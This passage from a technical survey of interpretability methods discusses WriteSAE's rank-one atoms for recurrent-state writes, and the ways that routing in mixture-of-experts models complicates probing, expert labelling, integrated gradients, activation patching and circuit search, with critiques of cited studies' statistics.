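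Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, uses a causal test instead. The main subject is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers. The state of each head in these layers is a matrix, which changes at every token as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The first term shrinks the old state and erases some of what it held under the key $k_t$. The second, which Young calls the *write*, stores the value $v_t$ under that key. The write is a rank-one matrix, so two vectors with 256 numbers in total determine all 16,384 of its entries.

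WriteSAE requires every dictionary entry, or *atom*, to be a rank-one matrix $v_i w_i^{\top}$, the same form as a write. An ordinary SAE would flatten the state into one long vector, and its atoms could be any pattern of 16,384 numbers. Young trained the SAEs to reconstruct states recorded on 5,000 passages of web text. Most of the tests use one head in layer 9, where 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active at least once on new text.

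### The replacement test

At a token where the SAE is active, Young replaces the model's own write with the most active atom, at the strength given by the SAE, and lets the model continue. Young measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, and compares this with the effects of deleting the write and of inserting a random atom at the same strength.

| Model | Tokens tested | Atom better than deletion |
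|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, three layers | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |

The Qwen3.5-0.8B result holds across the 15 heads of layer 9 with active atoms, where the rate ranged from 82.6% to 93.2%. Writes in Mamba-2 have a different form, so Young changed the form of the atoms to match.

Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, however. At a typical token in Qwen3.5-0.8B, deleting the write moved the predictions 1.55 times as far as replacing it with an atom did, so the atom prevented about a third of the disturbance. Deletion itself may also do little harm. Removing the writes wherever one large group of atoms was active raised the model's prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token, while inserting random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226. The random comparison is good evidence that an atom's direction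 matters, but the test doesn't show that an atom captures everything in a write.

The atoms don't need to be very similar to the writes they replace. Young divided them into "registers", whose average cosine similarity to the model's writes was 0.26, and "bundles", which were less similar. Registers beat deletion 91.4% of the time and bundles 89.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In Mamba-2, an atom's similarity to the writes didn't predict its success.

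### Predicting the effect on a word

Young also derived a formula for how adding an atom to the state changes the score of a possible next token:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{token}} \approx G\,\langle w_i, q_t\rangle\,\langle v_i, u_{\text{token}}\rangle.$$

$G$ is the product of the forget gates $\alpha$ since the edit, so it measures how much of the atom is left. The first inner product measures how strongly the current query $q_t$ reads the atom, and the second measures how well the atom's content matches the token's output vector $u_{\text{token}}$. If two gates of 0.9 and 0.8 have acted since the edit, then $G = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. With inner products of 0.5 and 2, the token's score rises by $0.72 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.72$.

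To derive the formula, Young subtracts the unedited run from the edited one. The later writes are the same in both, so they cancel and leave only the decaying trace of the edit. The formula is still approximate because it ignores any erasure of the atom by later keys and treats the layer's output as if it went straight to the final prediction, skipping the layers in between.

In the main Qwen3.5-0.8B head, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes ($R^2 = 0.98$) without any fitted parameters, but that figure comes from only eight atoms. In a broader test on the same head, Young used the formula to choose directions that should raise particular tokens' scores. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. Young could still use the formula to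 steer some of the model's output by writing to the state. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, its $R^2$ was slightly negative, meaning it was less accurate than always predicting the average change.

### Where the method fails

Replacement in Qwen3.5-4B was no better than a coin toss, although that model's SAE reconstructed the states more accurately than the smaller model's. Young attributes this to training the SAE to reconstruct the whole state, when the test replaces a single write with an atom. A state is the sum of many decayed writes, so atoms can describe the total well without matching any single write. Equivariant SAEs show a similar gap between accurate reconstruction and useful features. Young proposes adding a term to the training loss that rewards alignment with the writes, but hasn't tested it.

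RWKV-7 was also near chance, at 45.3%. Its writes have rank two, and Young gave the atoms the same rank, so matching the rank isn't enough to make replacement work.

Building in the rank-one shape may not be necessary in the model with the best results, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young trained an ordinary SAE on flattened states and then replaced each dictionary entry with the closest rank-one matrix. In the model's main head, these matrices beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. The built-in shape did help in Mamba-2, where the rate was 76.30% for the ordinary SAE's matrices and 82.85% for WriteSAE.

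The atoms also depend heavily on the random seed used to train the SAE. The numbers of registers and bundles stayed fairly stable across runs, but fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in another run. A second SAE trained on the same states would probably not contain atom F1335, for example, which is active at punctuation next to the numerals in lists and could naturally be described as part of how the model handles lists.

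## Probing, attribution and patching in mixture-of-experts models

Probes, gradients and patches all run on mixture-of-experts models, but routing interferes with each of them. A probe inside an expert can use activations only from the tokens that the router sent there. Gradients don't capture the jump in output when a model switches from one expert to another. A patch in one layer usually changes which experts later layers select.

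### An expert sees only some of the tokens

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons have values only for the tokens the router sends to that expert, whereas every neuron in an ordinary transformer has a value at every token. The router therefore filters the data available to train a probe on those neurons, and its choices may depend on the property the probe is meant to detect.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 tokens that are digits and 1,000 that are not, and the router sends 90 of the digits and 10 of the others to one expert. A probe that labels every token as a digit, without using the neurons, has an F1 score of 0.95 on those 100 tokens. Its F1 score over all 2,000 tokens is 0.16, because the expert never received the other 910 digits.

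Probing the residual stream avoids this, because every token has a vector there. Another option is to include all tokens and set the neurons of unselected experts to zero, which tests the router and the expert together.

Comparing experts across models or layers requires matching them by behaviour, for example by the tokens they receive, rather than by number. Expert numbers are arbitrary from one model to the next, and *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) points out that they are also local to each router, so the same number in two layers of one model refers to two unrelated experts.

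### Are expert neurons easier to read?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six mixture-of-experts models with six *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. They asked how many neurons a linear probe needs to detect a concept. For each neuron $j$, they computed the difference between its average activation with and without the concept,

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{no concept}]\,\big|,$$

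kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. If a probe with $k = 1$ does well, the concept probably has a neuron of its own. If accuracy recovers only at $k = 32$ or 64, many neurons share the work.

The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (such as being inside a fraction), 20 features of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as being all digits. For each concept, the researchers sampled 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept, and used a quarter of the data for testing. They trained probes on every layer. In the mixture-of-experts models, they also trained probes on every expert, using only the tokens routed to that expert. They reported the best score found anywhere in the model.

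Expert neurons did better in all four categories. The gap was largest at $k = 1$, where experts often scored close to 1 and dense models scored poorly. To check whether the advantage came from size, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about seven billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about one billion of them per token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher. Scores were also higher in models that select a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which selects a quarter, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects about 6%.

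### How fair is the comparison?

The researchers controlled for size by matching most pairs on active parameters, and the two OLMo models also have similar total parameter counts. However, they didn't equalize the number of attempts. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so each concept gets 32 attempts at every value of $k$, while OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which gives 1,024.

The test sets for expert probes are also smaller. A dense probe has 1,250 test tokens, while an OLMoE expert receives an eighth of them on average, or about 156. If every probe were guessing between two equally common answers, the best of 32 dense probes would get about 53% right and the best of 1,024 expert probes about 63%. Chance therefore widens the gap, but it can't produce near-perfect scores.

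The router's filtering could raise the experts' probe scores. Herbst and colleagues balanced the classes before routing, so an expert that receives mostly one class can score highly, as the digit expert did. Picking the best expert then favours those with unbalanced data. The researchers acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse first filter, and they exclude the other tokens to measure the representation inside the expert. That is a reasonable aim, but the dense model's probes had to classify all the tokens without that filtering. A fairer test would train probes on OLMo-7B's neurons using only the tokens that each OLMoE expert receives, and would report the best of the 1,024 results for each model.

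The trend with sparser routing has the same weakness. Models that select a smaller share of their experts also offer more experts to try:

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected | Share | Layers | Experts to try, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 32 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 24 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 16 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 6 | 9% | 28 | 1,848 |
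| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 4 | 6% | 47 | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6% | 48 | 6,144 |

Sparse routing may well make neurons easier to read, as the paper concludes, but these results can't separate that effect from the extra attempts.

A different measurement favours dense models. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each output coordinate of a layer and test the description on new passages. A standard mixture-of-experts model scored 0.268 and a dense one 0.375. These coordinates hold the sum of all the selected experts' outputs, so the neurons within each expert could still be interpretable. Researchers have also designed models to be easier to interpret. Mankash and colleagues built one in which each expert writes to separate coordinates, and it scored 0.523. Monet and MoE-X are earlier examples.

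### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next treated each expert as a single unit and gave it a label in plain English. They measured an expert's activity at a token by $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|_2$, the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, because a selected expert may still output almost nothing. A language model then read 20 of the passages on which the expert was most active and wrote a one-sentence label. To score the label, a language model used it to tell ten other passages on which the expert was highly active from ten that belonged to different experts. Most experts scored above 0.8. For example, one OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

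Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that this test is easy, because with ten passages of each kind, answering "active" every time already scores 0.67. They drew passages from everything routed to an expert instead of its strongest activations, and used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, so that always answering "active" scores 0.26. Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method then averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored exactly zero. The scoring prompt was also stricter, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But we would expect this drop if the labels describe what activates an expert most strongly and leave out the rest of what is routed to it.

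One failure that Herbst and colleagues analysed themselves fits this explanation. In 11 of the 20 passages for an OLMoE expert, the expert was completing "i.e.", so it was labelled as predicting the second half of common abbreviations. It also completed "jungle", "Nissen" and file paths. The label matched none of the wrong passages, but only three of the ten right ones.

The researchers also tested whether labelled experts affect the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, they generated sentences containing a trigger word, where the expert should be active according to its label, and a target word it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output raised the target's score. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

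A place in the top eight means little here. Only eight experts run and the rest contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. The paper also reports that in 80% of cases the expert wasn't selected on sentences written for other experts, but an expert picked at random would be absent for 87.5% of tokens. The router's consistent selection of the experts on their own sentences is better evidence, because an expert would be selected by chance only one time in eight.

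The ranking is also a linear estimate of each expert's contribution, and nobody tested it by removing an expert. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) disabled experts in other models. After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. That was among the largest effects found, and the experiment disabled only the top-weighted expert in each layer, so most experts probably matter less.

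### Domain, token or task?

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialize in. Some report experts for broad domains such as biology or code, while others find that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue instead that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

The paper's numerical evidence comes from grouping the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measuring how far the tokens each OLMoE expert promotes depart from the layer's average. In late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because merging fine groups into coarse ones can hide a departure but can't create one. The lower score with 10 clusters is more informative, since an expert devoted to a broad subject such as biology should score highly there.

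Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert handles a collection of unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoder features from the layer to predict which experts the router would select, took the 20 most predictive features for each expert, and sorted these features into about 50 clusters by the meaning of their written descriptions. If an expert covered one coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. One expert, for example, responded to C preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices.

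Requiring each expert to handle a single cluster is a demanding test of the domain view. gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts per layer, so some must handle more than one of the 50 clusters. But perfect sorting by domain would need only about two clusters per expert, far fewer than 11. Experts therefore seem to have some theme but also to handle much that falls outside it.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training usually includes a *load-balancing loss*, a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. If a training batch contains few topics, this penalty forces the router to spread each topic over many experts.

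Their labelling method, RouterInterp, describes each expert using its 45 most predictive features and passages where those features were active and the router did or didn't select the expert. Its labels scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of each expert's most frequent tokens. This is the best evidence for the mixed view, although a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained.

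Mixed routing is consistent with the finding about single neurons. An expert could receive both C code and recipes but have separate neurons that each respond to only one of them. Lasy and colleagues also make this point, and it would explain why probes on an expert's neurons give clean results while a one-sentence label for the whole expert often fails.

### Routing follows the geometry of the activations

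Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that there is nothing special to explain about experts. A router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$, so the scores of two tokens can differ by only so much:

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_i - h_j\|.$$

Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar experts, and a sharper version of this bound held on five models. Quite different vectors can also get similar scores, so an expert's identity captures only part of the information in the vector. The same word can also go to different experts in different contexts. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" in everyday text and "apple" in code shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later ones.

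Wang and colleagues also found that when different models answered the same maths question, about 60% of their expert use overlapped, no more than when they answered different questions. But unless the models share an ancestor, experts with the same number in different models don't correspond, so a low overlap isn't evidence for or against specialization.

The router and its experts also influence each other during training. If the router sends a token with vector $x$ to expert $i$, the gradients for the router's weights $r_i$ and for each row $w_{i,k}$ of the expert's input weights are both multiples of $x$:

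$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\,x.$$

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) explain in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that the router's weights and the experts' weights accumulate the same tokens, so a high router score should go with strong activity inside the expert. They confirmed this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also removed the router's direction from the experts' inputs while keeping the selected experts and their weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the model's loss between 1.6 and 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. The experts therefore also use the direction that the router uses to assign tokens.

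A load-balancing loss weakens this connection, because it sends every router row a gradient from every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in load balancing. In the layers measured, the average cosine similarity between the router's rows for different experts was between 0.57 and 0.63 with the balancing loss, and between 0.13 and 0.32 with a per-expert bias adjustment instead. How specialized experts look may therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the architecture, which complicates comparisons between published models.

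### Paths through several layers

A single expert may be too small a unit of analysis. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) followed about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that shared the same top-ranked expert at each layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it appeared in a Python type annotation, before a list or in a time of day.

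There are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers with 32 experts each. Two tokens that share a path must have been similar in all nine layers, so some coherence is inevitable. In a better test, Ye and colleagues split each vector into a *router-visible* part, which lies in the row space of the router's matrix, and a *router-blind* part, which can't affect routing in that layer. They then clustered tokens by each part separately. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable in both cases. But ten tokens sampled from a cluster included 4.3 different tokens on average when grouped by the visible part, and only 1.1 when grouped by the blind part. The router seems to sort tokens by something closer to meaning or function than to spelling.

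The split also helps with probing. If a probe can read a property only from the blind part, that layer's router can't be using it, though the property may still affect routing in later layers. In Ye and colleagues' six models, the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert in about 65% to 75% of cases, compared with about 35% for the visible part. The comparison favours the blind part because it is usually much larger. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions are visible to a router.

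### Sparse autoencoders on large models

An SAE trained on the residual stream needs no change for a mixture-of-experts model. *Qwen-Scope* provides two SAEs for each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one with about 32,000 dictionary entries and one with about 128,000 to capture finer features. These SAEs are applied to the residual stream after the layer has summed its experts' outputs, so a feature isn't tied to the expert that produced it.

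In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) instead gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects an expert, the SAE uses only that expert's dictionary. They compared this with three controls. Two choose the dictionary by the expert's rank in the router's ordering, and the third reshuffles the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every passage. The table shows the share of variance explained when the dictionary reconstructs an expert's output, and when it predicts that output from the expert's input.

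| Dictionary chosen by | Features considered per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Reshuffled expert | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing the expert improves reconstruction even compared with a control that has 16 times as many features to choose from. Some of the advantage is built in, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, and its dictionary has to cover only those. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured how much of the advantage this explains. They also didn't check whether people can interpret the features, which better reconstruction doesn't guarantee.

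### Gradients across a hard choice

Suppose a layer sends its input to one expert when $x$ is below 0.5 and to another otherwise, and the experts output constants:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } x < 0.5,\\ 2 & \text{if } x \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

The gradient is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it doesn't exist. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 therefore gives a score of 0, even though the output falls by 3. Taking more steps along the path doesn't help, because the gradient is zero at each one. Deletion with a baseline of 0 gives the correct drop.

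Integrated gradients normally guarantees that the scores add up to the change in output, but this holds only if the output has no jumps along the path. If it jumps at the points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$, the change is

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^{+}) - f(\tau_j^{-})\big],$$

and the method recovers only the integral. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove that adding second derivatives doesn't recover the jumps either, however finely one samples the path.

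Ordinary training software does not warn of this, because it computes gradients only through the weights of the selected experts, as *ProbMoE* (2026) describes. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the boundaries between routes have zero volume, so an input almost never lies exactly on one, but a tiny change to an input near a boundary can switch experts.

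How large is a jump? In the usual case, one selected expert $a$ swaps places with one unselected expert $b$. At that moment their router scores are equal. If the model uses the same scores to select experts and to weight them, both have the same weight $g$, the other weights don't change, and the layer's output jumps by

$$g\,\big(E_b(x) - E_a(x)\big).$$

The layer in the example uses one expert with a weight of 1, so the jump is $-3$. In a layer that selects eight experts, the one that drops out has the lowest score and perhaps a weight of 0.05, which would shrink the same jump to $-0.15$. The typical jump in a modern model is therefore probably small, but a path from a blank input to a real one can cross many boundaries in dozens of layers.

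These errors occur in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE's answers to 120 questions, starting from all-zero token vectors. When the model chose its experts afresh at each step of the path, the scores were far from summing to the total change in its output. Holding the routes fixed removed much of the discrepancy, and low-precision arithmetic may account for some of the rest.

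### Patching one layer reroutes the next

*RouteVerify* (2026) distinguishes three places to patch a mixture-of-experts layer. Replacing the router's scores changes which experts run and how much weight they get. Replacing the experts' combined output leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Replacing the residual stream after the layer also replaces what attention and earlier layers contributed. Patching the residual stream replaces more of the computation, so its larger effect doesn't show that routing is unimportant.

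After a patch at any location, the later layers recompute their routing. Suppose the residual stream holds a single number, 0.4, and the next layer adds the output of one of the two experts above. Without the patch, the result is $0.4 + 5 = 5.4$. A patch that changes 0.4 to 0.7 also switches the expert, so the result is $0.7 + 2 = 2.7$. With the route frozen, it would be $0.7 + 5 = 5.7$. The patch therefore lowers the output by 2.7 with free routing but raises it by 0.3 with frozen routing.

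Both numbers are valid. The frozen run isolates the effect of the activation along the original route, while the free run measures what the model would do, including the switch to a different expert. But the frozen run sends the patched token to an expert that the router would have rejected, so the unmodified model would never perform that computation.

Xu and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one selected expert in each of two or three layers with an unselected one and recorded the change in the score gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. They then repeated each edit while keeping the choice of experts in later layers fixed, though the weights on those experts could still change. The last two rows give the error of a prediction made from first and second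 derivatives at five points along the path.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed a later route | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Later layers with changed routes, average | 3.18 | 2.27 |
| Average size of effect, free routes | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of effect, frozen routes | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two effects | 0.058 | 0.123 |
| Prediction error, free routes | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
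| Prediction error, frozen routes | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Derivatives predict the effect of an edit almost perfectly when the routes are frozen. If the routes are free to change, the prediction error is about half the size of a typical effect in Qwen and a third in Gemma. Using 20 points instead of 5 barely reduced this error, as the formula for jumps implies. This is good evidence that changes of expert cause the error, rather than ordinary curvature.

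Xu and colleagues stress that frozen edits keep more than 90% of the average effect, but individual effects can change much more. In Qwen, the frozen and free effects of a single edit differ by 0.058 on average, more than half the size of a typical effect. Freezing makes some effects larger and others smaller, and these changes largely cancel in the average. A researcher who relies on the frozen run alone could therefore badly misjudge how much a particular expert mattered.

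To reduce this error, they build a simplified model of the later layers from the outputs of all candidate experts and the derivatives that link each layer to later routers. They run it once with free routes and once with frozen ones, and add the difference to the derivative-based prediction. This cut the error by 60% to 63% on three sets of questions for Qwen and by 22% to 47% for Gemma. The method takes more computation than running the edited model, so for now it is more practical to run each patch with both free and frozen routes and report both effects.

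### Searching for circuits

A dense model with 48 layers has 48 feed-forward blocks, and a search for circuits has to consider 1,128 pairs of them. Treating each expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B as a separate component gives 6,144 components and about 18.5 million pairs in different layers. Only eight experts per layer run for any one token, which leaves 384 components and about 72,000 pairs. Finding a circuit for one token is therefore much easier than it would be if every expert ran. Showing that the same circuit handles other inputs is harder, because they may use different experts.

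Very few tokens may follow the same path through every layer. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the variety of paths through a model with 24 layers of 16 experts each. Over about seven million tokens, the entropy of the paths was 22.2 bits, equivalent to 4.8 million equally common paths. The maximum for a sample of that size is 22.7 bits, which would require every token to take a different path, so the true variety could be much greater than the sample shows.

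Patching between two prompts is also harder when the model routes them to different experts. If an expert runs on "Michael Jordan" but not on "Pelé", the second run has no activation to replace. A researcher can force the expert to run, but must then drop another expert or run one more than the model normally uses, and either change adds its own effect to that of the patch.

Researchers also can't reliably shorten the search by testing experts one at a time. Xu and colleagues added up the measured effects of single replacements to predict which five of 32 combinations would be most influential. On average, this found 69% of the true top five in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. Each single measurement already included any rerouting that the replacement caused, but two replacements together can change which experts a later router selects even when neither would do so alone.
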